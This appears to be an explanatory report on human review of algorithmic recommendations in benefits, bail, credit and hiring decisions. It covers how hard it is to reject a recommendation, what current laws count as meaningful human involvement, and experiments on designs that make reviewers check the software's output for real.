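Making rejections harder could improve decisions if most rejections are mistakes, but the result depends on which rejections it prevents. Suppose two offices each have 100 cases in which an official wants to reject a yes-or-no recommendation. Some officials have new evidence, such as a repair log, and are right 80% of the time, while others have only a hunch and are right 30% of the time. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions are correct.

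| | Office A: 60 with evidence, 40 hunches | Office B: 20 with evidence, 80 hunches |
|---|---|---|
| Officials make all the rejections | 60 | 40 |
| A cost stops three quarters of each type | 45 | 55 |
| Officials must accept every recommendation | 40 | 60 |
| A cost stops only the hunches | 76 | 72 |

Making recommendations harder to reject worsens decisions in Office A but improves them in Office B, even when the added difficulty is the same. Angelova and colleagues' findings suggest that many courts resemble Office B, although even there, making every rejection equally hard is much worse than stopping only those based on hunches. To stop only hunches, rejecting a recommendation has to become easier as the official's own information improves.

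Marta's form may make a well-founded rejection harder than an unfounded one. She has to fetch the repair log from another department's database and attach it, while an official with only a hunch can pick a reason from the list and type a vague sentence. If the software already displayed the log, Marta could meet a requirement for evidence in seconds, and the requirement would still stop an official who had none.

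An official fears blame less as she becomes more certain, but her confidence may have little to do with her accuracy. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges rejected recommendations as often as the better judges did, so they apparently didn't know they were weaker.

### What a better algorithm cannot settle

Better software would make more rejections mistaken, but some disagreements are about how to weigh harms rather than what will happen. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 20% risk of misconduct and still disagree about releasing him, because one considers a bad release three times as harmful as a needless detention and the other considers it nine times as harmful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a risk threshold normative, which means that data alone can't determine it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be unnecessarily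 severe unless a court considers new crimes harmful enough.

Sentencing involves more than risk. A young offender, for example, may be more likely to reoffend but deserve less blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice partly according to age, employment and marital status, mostly towards leniency. These departures could reflect legitimate aims that the tool does not account for. But judges also gave longer sentences to Black offenders when they departed from the advice, so departures can also reflect prejudice. Angelova and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because, in the city they studied, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Their results are therefore a poor guide to decisions with several legitimate aims.

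Software also lacks facts that nobody has recorded in a form it can use. The judge in Wisconsin had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Such facts help only if people use them well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate judges reduced crime more than the judges did. The model had less information but applied the judges' usual approach consistently, so the judges' inconsistency seems to have hurt their decisions more than the extra facts helped. Adding the repair log to Marta's software would fix Ms Daly's case, but another claimant may have an innocent explanation that only she remembers.

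This is one reason people affected by a decision often have a right to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. A hearing can bring out facts missing from the file, and many people would also think it unfair to take away someone's income without listening to her, even if the prediction turned out to be right. But a hearing does little to help Ms Daly if Marta believes her about the leak and still can't spare the forty-five minutes needed to continue the payments.

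## What the law counts as a human decision

Under British and EU data protection law, Ms Daly's right to have a person look at her case can depend on whether Marta's click already counts as a human decision. Many legal duties apply only when software decides without real human involvement. An office can therefore avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, and a reviewer who signs without reading the case costs the least.

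*Humans in the lead* (2026), which London's local government innovation office (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is one of the protections people get when a decision is. These roles can conflict. If a court accepts Marta's click as human involvement, Ms Daly loses her right under data protection law to ask for a person to intervene, though she could still use the ordinary benefits appeal.

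Having a human sign off on an automated decision may not make the person it affects any safer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or lack the time, context or skills to judge a case.

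### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

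Regulators have long held that Article 22 still applies to a decision when the human review is only a token one. In a 2019 summary of British and European guidance, the ICO wrote that reviewers must have "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it rather than apply it routinely. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

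### The SCHUFA judgment

Later that year, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a company that said it made no decisions. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks and other businesses.

A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred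 the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract.

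The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information about its calculation that Article 22 decisions require, and the bank couldn't give it because it generally wouldn't know how the score worked. In a 2025 judgment about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

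SCHUFA in effect argued that it provided decision support. The judgment shows that this defence can fail even if somebody at a bank formally refuses the loan. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observed that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and the overall rate at which a bank's decisions match the scores may be a poor guide to how much it relies on them. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 150 have low scores. It refuses 147 of those, and also refuses 250 of the other 850 for reasons such as an unstable job. Its decisions match the scores in only about 75% of cases, but it refuses 98% of applicants with low scores.

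Even the 98% figure doesn't show whether staff relied on the score or reached the same conclusion independently. The CJEU did not examine what bank staff did with the score, so it is still unclear how courts should treat an officer who thinks hard about each case but nearly always agrees with the score.

It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to an organisation that both runs the software and makes the decision. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection because SCHUFA held information the bank lacked. Marta's office uses its own system and could explain it, so a court might focus on her review instead of treating the software's score as the decision. British courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

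The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. If the law did, the scoring could continue with safeguards, so classing a score as a decision doesn't automatically forbid the scoring.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers systems that only advise. Its duties for "high-risk" systems apply to a list of uses that includes credit scoring and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. A provider is exempt from those duties if its system doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work, but this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Marta's software would therefore probably count as high-risk if her city were in the EU.

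Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 sets out what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias, particularly if the system provides recommendations;
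- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Clause (b) is unusual in putting a psychological finding into law, but awareness may not be enough if checking an answer takes more effort than an official can spare.

Clause (d) comes closest to protecting practical independence. A system that gave Marta no way to continue Ms Daly's payments would plainly breach it, but one that let her do so after forty-five minutes of paperwork might comply, because the clause doesn't limit how long an override may take. A lawyer could argue that such paperwork prevents effective oversight, but the provider could cite the words "appropriate and proportionate" and reply that a serious decision needs a full record.

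Much of Marta's difficulty also comes from her employer, which set the quota and requires the second signature. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official with eight minutes per file arguably lacks the necessary support, although the article doesn't mention time.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in areas such as policing and border control if the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Clauses (a) to (e) mainly concern what an overseer is able to do, whereas this rule requires people to confirm the particular result.

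None of these oversight duties applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the *National Law Review* in July 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

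### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

The Act also changed the rules for solely automated decisions that have significant effects. The old law prohibited them, with some exceptions. The new one generally allows them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. While the bill was in Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that this change removed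 people's general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could exclude rubber-stamping, or declare a fairly light review sufficient.

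The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, Marta's decisions would not count as entirely automated even if she never opened a file, because she has a reject button. The test protects her formal power to decide, whether or not she can realistically use it.

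### How the regulator interprets it

Draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what meaningful involvement requires. ADM stands for automated decision-making. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
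- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement. Organisations should also record how a person was involved.

The last criterion might not help Ms Daly. Marta could study the facts behind the recommendation, the water use and the phone contract, and never learn about the leak. An older rule of British public law, the "Tameside duty", may require more. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the question correctly. Huq discusses this duty in connection with AI recommendations, and it could require Marta to open the repair log. But judges usually let officials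 decide how much inquiry is enough unless their choice was unreasonable, and an office could argue that checking other departments' databases in every case would be too slow.

The ICO's earlier advice was that reviewers should feel confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The five criteria in the 2026 draft don't mention penalties, although the ICO says the list isn't exhaustive.

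### Employers who thought they had decision support

The ICO looked at automated recruitment tools and reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates themselves. The evidence indicated that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to look at low scorers' scores or answers.

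In one of the ICO's examples, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on whether the manager read their answers.

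Suppose 1,000 people apply and the manager properly reviews 200 of them. Under the ICO's reasoning, the rejections of the other 800 are solely automated. The employer could make its involvement meaningful by spending five minutes on each of these candidates, which would take about 67 hours. Or it could leave the rejections to the software and apply the legal safeguards. If 5% of the 800 asked for a human review and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 20 hours. Clicking "reject" at three seconds a candidate would take only 40 minutes, so the employer has a strong incentive to pass that off as human involvement.

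These findings also cast doubt on low official figures for automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using ADM in 2024, and 10% of large ones did. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true ADM is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But most employers in the recruitment inquiry also believed that their tools only supported human decisions, and the ICO concluded that they were wrong. If other organisations make the same mistake, the survey figures are too low.

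The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the ICO has yet to finalise it after a consultation that closed in May 2026. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

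### California, Arizona and Australia

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision technology in September 2025. The rules apply to businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare, and those already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people in advance, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

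The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that part. The final rules therefore don't cover a recruiter who reads the whole application and then gives the AI's score great weight, although the earlier draft probably would have.

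Australia has adopted something closer to the earlier Californian draft. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make or inform significant decisions. *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), by the Australian law firm Holding Redlich, explains that this can include a program that is a key factor in a decision made by a person. An organisation can't avoid the duty simply by adding a human reviewer, but the duty only requires disclosure and doesn't give anyone a new right to have their case reviewed.

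Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a medical director, a senior doctor at the health insurer, to individually review a claim or a request for advance approval before the insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The doctor must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including a nurse or software.

Signing denials in batches of 50, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with individual review. But the law sets no minimum review time, and the word "solely" leaves room for a doctor to glance at one test result, adopt the recommendation and claim to have relied on both. Arizona's rule also applies only to denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. This makes denial slower than approval, the reverse of Marta's system, where the harmful decision takes one click.

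### What each rule requires of the reviewer

The table compares what the rules require of a person for their involvement to count. The first row includes regulators' guidance on Article 22, and the third uses the ICO's draft.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Enough time | Information beyond the output | Evidence that outcomes change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, all relevant data | Real influence, but no set measure |
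| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not required |
| UK general test | Yes | Yes | Not stated | The data behind the decision | Real influence and a record of involvement |
| UK intelligence services | An opportunity is enough | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not required |
| California | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, any relevant information | Not required |
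| Arizona | Yes | Yes, a medical director | Not stated, but reviews must be individual | Partly, through independent judgement | Not required |

None of these rules expressly guarantees enough time for review or requires an organisation to show how often its reviewers change the result. Their authority and competence are easier to prove, since a job description and a training certificate may be enough.

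None of them requires rejecting a recommendation to be as easy as accepting it, either. Suppose Marta reads every file and may reject any recommendation, but must write a justification only when she rejects one, as caseworkers who use IPIC reportedly must. She has the necessary authority under Article 22, and the extra paperwork wouldn't by itself make her decisions solely automated. But if she accepted nearly every recommendation, a claimant could cite the paperwork as a reason to doubt that she had any real influence.

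Under the AI Act, the question would be whether she can still override the output "in any particular situation" despite the form. She almost certainly can if it asks only for a short explanation. If she can't finish the form within her working day, she might not be able to, and her employer could then also be at fault under Article 26 for failing to support her.

Marta would probably pass the ICO's draft test if she studied each file, because she has discretion to change the result. She would fail if the form led her to stop reading and confirm every high score, like the hiring manager with the red candidates. The draft deals least well with the case in between, in which she reads carefully, thinks the recommendation is probably wrong, and accepts it to avoid the paperwork. The file would still show that a trained official with full authority considered the evidence.

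California's rules don't cover public bodies, but a lender's employee in the same position would probably count as human involvement if she analysed all the relevant information. Arizona's law would require a medical director to review each denial even if the insurer demanded written reasons only for approvals. The insurer's demand could undermine the director's independent judgement, but the law doesn't expressly prohibit it.

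### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Better definitions may not solve the problem if reviewers can't do what the law expects of them. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input.

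Green's first objection, based on earlier research, is that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them, because they often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. His second objection is that the policies do harm. A government can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, even if the checks don't work. When something goes wrong, the official can take the blame instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

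He proposes to make institutions responsible in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved. Marta's city would have to test whether officials with her form and quota catch the software's errors. Adding a signature wouldn't remove this duty, because it would come from using the algorithm.

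Part of Green's empirical objection depends on the task. People do sometimes catch errors, as the child-maltreatment hotline workers did. Green's proposal would still allow human oversight wherever an agency had evidence that it worked.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that a person may be involved in a decision not only to correct errors but also to treat those affected with dignity, slow down the process or take responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they want a person to perform and then provide what that role requires. On this view, Marta's review may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors, provided she has time to perform the role she is given.

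Johann Laux, in a 2023 article on the AI Act, agrees that individual overseers can be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes building distrust of them into the institution, for example by making overseers justify their decisions, decide in groups and serve limited terms. People would still be involved in individual cases, but each case would depend less on one person's diligence. This would also cost more, and a group that sees only the software's version of a case can miss the same leaking pipe that Marta missed.

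Green's own remedy has a similar weakness. The agency that wants the system would write the justification, and the public may know too little about the system to object. A council that hopes to recover money might approve software that wrongly suspends people's benefits. Approval before adoption can't show whether a system still works two years later, so the agency would have to keep testing the software and the people who review its output.

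## How to make rejection cheaper and measure independence

An agency that tests its reviewers, as Green proposes, may find that they accept most of the software's errors. The remedy depends on why. Extra time won't help an official who knows a recommendation is wrong but fears the blame for rejecting it, and protection from blame won't help one who never opened the file. Making every rejection easier can also backfire, because officials may then act on bad hunches as well as well-founded objections.

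### Making no recommendation in doubtful cases

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame, a judge who gets no recommendation has none to go against and weighs the two possible errors as society would. They therefore suggest a third output, such as "don't know", for cases where the tool's prediction is least certain.

Suppose a tool estimates that 200 defendants each have a 30% risk of offending or missing court. A bad release is again three times as harmful as a needless detention, so release is the better choice when the risk is below 25%. At the hearing, the judge learns facts the tool lacks and can tell that 100 of these defendants have a 15% risk and the other 100 have a 45% risk. The table uses the earlier values for blame and measures harm in units of one needless detention.

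| Tool's output | Highest risk she releases | Her decisions | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jail" | 10% | Jails all 200 | 140 |
| "Release" | 50% | Releases all 200 | 180 |
| "Don't know" | 25% | Releases the lower-risk 100, jails the rest | 100 |

Making no recommendation helps here because the judge has useful information of her own. If she couldn't tell the two groups apart, she would do no better without a recommendation.

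McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer who can use a neutral output can always find a policy that does at least as well as the person alone and the tool alone. The proof assumes that the designer knows how the judge will respond and that a neutral output exposes the judge to no extra blame.

Dropping the recommendation may not be enough if the judge still sees a risk score, since she may treat a high score as advice to jail. In the model, hiding middling scores can help a judge who feels pressure to follow that advice, but it worsens the decisions of a judge who doesn't, because it removes useful information. Either way, the judge has to settle the most doubtful cases with less help, which probably takes longer.

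### A hiring experiment with selective advice

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested several ways of giving advice. Their 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions online. Whether an invented applicant was good depended on the role, which participants could see, and on a personality type from A to E, which only the algorithm could use. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of the role alone, or of the type alone, would be right 76% of the time.

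The researchers randomly assigned participants to get no advice or advice from one of four algorithms. The standard algorithm recommended hiring an applicant if at least half of the applicants of that type were good. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of this calculation, because participants already knew to hire them. Their advice differed only for type E, which the complementary algorithm recommended against hiring. The other two algorithms were versions of these that made no recommendation for types B and C.

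| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Standard | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Standard, none for B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, none for B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Withholding some recommendations improved the standard algorithm by 2.6 percentage points but didn't improve the complementary one, whose 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. Changing the advice for a single personality type helped more than withholding it for two. People who got the complementary advice rejected it more often than people who got the standard advice, yet they made fewer mistakes. Choosing the algorithm with the highest agreement rate would have meant choosing the least accurate of the four.

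The experiment didn't test whether withholding advice reduces the fear of blame, because a mistake carried the same penalty whether or not participants had followed the advice. Participants also had a chart showing exactly how role and type determined quality, which a real designer would rarely have. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who got advice answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the results for them were mostly not significant. Selective advice may therefore need careful explanation, which takes training time.

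McLaughlin and Spiess also propose a way to design such advice from an office's records. The designer compares the correct answers with the decisions staff made without advice, and recommends the opposite decision only for the kinds of case where reversing the staff's decision would help on average. An office that always shows recommendations has no current decisions made without advice, so it would have to hide some recommendations to collect them.

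### Paying people to work out the answer

Someone who accepts recommendations to save effort needs a reason to do the work. In Holstein and colleagues' model, one such reason is a bonus, θ (theta), for each correct answer a person works out alone. She then accepts a recommendation when:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

If the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, the last term is zero and she relies on herself or the software, whichever is more accurate. With the earlier figures, an effort cost of 1 and an accuracy of 85%, the right bonus is about 1.2. With a bonus of 3, she would ignore even a perfect system.

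Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They could see the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to classify the photograph themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for classifying it themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

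| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI answers accepted where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus cut acceptance by about three quarters without improving accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on photographs where people outperform the AI, but by only one point overall. Both bonuses also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on photographs where the AI was more accurate.

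Some of the apparent independence was fake, because people could click "solve", enter the answer the AI had just shown them and collect the bonus. The rate of choosing to solve and then giving the AI's answer was 17.3% without a bonus, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some of these people may have reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted copying the AI's answer for the money.

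The targeted bonus also increased mental workload. Multiplying the average number of photographs completed by the average accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes for people with this bonus, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. An office with a long queue might not want to accept that lower output.

The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. Accuracy rose by only 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 where people outperform the AI. Holstein and colleagues report these gains as statistically significant, but differences of that size would not normally be significant with 60 people in each group.

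A targeted bonus would also have done little to help Ms Daly. It rewards checking when the software's confidence is low, but her score of 87 made that confidence appear high, so Marta would have had no extra reason to open the repair log.

### Judging first and separating the advice

People who give their own answer before seeing a recommendation form their first judgment without its influence. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others with 199 people who chose ingredients to replace in meals. The other two designs made people wait for the AI's advice or showed it only if they asked. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

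Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial, where doctors gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) examines a stricter separation, in which the first person never sees the advice. Software compares her answer with its own. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and the majority answer is used. The first person never has to reject a recommendation, so she has no form to fill in and there is no record of her ignoring a warning.

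Let H be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the software. On a yes-or-no question, if all their errors are independent:

accuracy = H·A + (1 − H)·A·H + H·(1 − A)·H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the software are both right. In the second, only the software is right, and the second person agrees with it. In the third, only the first person is right, and the second person agrees with her. If people are right 80% of the time (H) and the software 90% (A), the combined accuracy is 92.8%, better than either alone. But if people are right only 56% of the time and the software 70%, the combined accuracy is about 66%, so the software would do better alone.

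With the first pair of figures, people and software disagree in 26% of cases. The workload for 1,000 cases would then be:

| Arrangement | Human judgements |
|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 1,000 |
| Judging first, then revising | 2,000 |
| Separated advice | 1,260 |

This count overstates the cost of judging first, because confirming an answer may take only seconds.

Cabitza and colleagues report that separated advice gave the highest accuracy for knee scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy videos (85%), while showing the advice immediately worked best for heart tracings (82%). In the knee-scan study, doctors saw the advice either immediately or after making their own judgment, so the figure for separated advice seems to come from combining their answers afterwards rather than from a hospital that used separated advice.

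The formula's assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful in an office like Marta's. If she saw only the water use and the phone contract, she might well agree with the software that Ms Daly had a partner, and nobody would then read the case a second time.

### Equal paperwork and protected time

If people must complete a form with written reasons only when they reject a recommendation, an office can require the same form when they accept one. Suppose officials handle 1,000 recommendations, reject 50, and need five minutes to write each reason. They would spend about four hours writing reasons for rejections alone, or about 83 hours writing them for every decision.

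A quicker option is to ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whichever way the official decided, which takes about eight hours. The software should make the request only after she has chosen, so she can't avoid it by accepting. Accepting and rejecting then involve the same expected amount of writing, and the office also learns something about acceptances. However, the office would lose the explanations for most rejections, which might have revealed a faulty rule. It would also still have to provide any reasons that the law requires for the person affected.

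Marta has a bigger problem, because a rejection takes her forty-five minutes and her quota allows eight per case. Her managers could protect that time by counting it towards the quota. If she rejected three recommendations a day, she would have time for about 43 other cases, so she would finish 46 instead of 60. The office would need about 30% more staff to clear the same number.

Rejecting a recommendation would take less time if the screen displayed the repair log and the software could draft a letter for either decision. If these changes cut a rejection to fifteen minutes, Marta could reject three recommendations and still finish about 57 cases. But with a finished letter for each choice, a careless rejection would be as easy as a careless acceptance, and neither letter would show that she had thought about the case.

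These figures are predictions from simple arithmetic, not trial results. Strom and colleagues' drug-alert trial supports the general point that difficulty changes decisions, but its near-total block was much harder to overcome than a form. An office could test equal paperwork directly by randomly assigning officials to the old or new form and comparing how many correct and incorrect recommendations each group rejects.

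### When agreement rises and checking collapses

An office that tries one of these remedies can't tell whether it worked from a change in the agreement rate. Suppose officials handle 1,000 cases a month and agree with the software in 90% of them. A year later they agree in 97%. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | First month | A year later: less checking | A year later: better software |
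|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct ones rejected | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct final decisions | 960 | 910 | 985 |

If officials have stopped checking, they now catch one error in five instead of four in five, and wrong decisions have risen from 40 to 90. If the software has improved, they still catch four errors in five, and wrong decisions have fallen to 15. There are 30 rejections in both cases, so the office's records would look the same.

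### Measuring changes of mind

If people record an answer before seeing the recommendation, an office can count how often they change it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied this and other measures to four medical studies in which doctors judged a case, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The studies come from the same research group as the work on separated advice and appear to overlap with it, so they aren't independent evidence.

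Their influence index measures how far a doctor's answers move towards the AI's:

influence = agreement with the AI after the advice − agreement before it

Both terms correct for chance agreement. An index of zero means the advice brought doctors no closer to the AI overall. The last row of the table shows the odds of a correct answer with the advice divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no change and 2 means the odds doubled.

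| | X-rays | Knee scans | Heart tracings | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 72% | 71% | 79% | 81% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 24% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Change in odds of a correct answer | 2.00 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

Doctors agreed with the AI about equally often on X-rays and knee scans, but for different reasons. The advice changed nearly a quarter of their answers on X-rays but few on knee scans, where they agreed with the AI about as much before seeing its advice as after. The X-ray results are less certain because only seven doctors took part, and each judged 12 images.

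Low influence can be a sign that people rely on the AI too little. When the doctors reading knee scans were wrong and the AI was right, Campagner and colleagues found that they were much more likely to keep their own answer than to correct it (odds ratio 6.94), so they stayed independent but gained little from the AI.

Campagner and colleagues also combine several results into a score for "appropriate influence", which is harder to interpret. It is negative for X-rays, even though the odds of a correct answer doubled. One reason is that when the doctor and the AI are both right, the score gives credit only if the doctor becomes more confident, which is impossible for a doctor who was already certain.

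All these measures depend on the first answer, and recording it takes time. An office could reduce this time by asking for first answers in only a sample of cases. People who know that advice is coming may also put less effort into their first answer.

### Planting known errors

The office can test checking more directly by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many of them people reject. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and records whether the screener notices them.

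If Marta's managers planted 20 wrong recommendations, officials who catch 80% of errors would reject about 16 of them, while officials who catch 20% would reject about four. A sample of 20 is enough to detect a drop that large, and at eight minutes a case it takes less than three hours of staff time. Detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 70%, would take nearly 300 planted errors in each period.

The managers also need to count how often people reject correct recommendations. Otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Too much testing could lead people to reject good advice because they expect planted errors.

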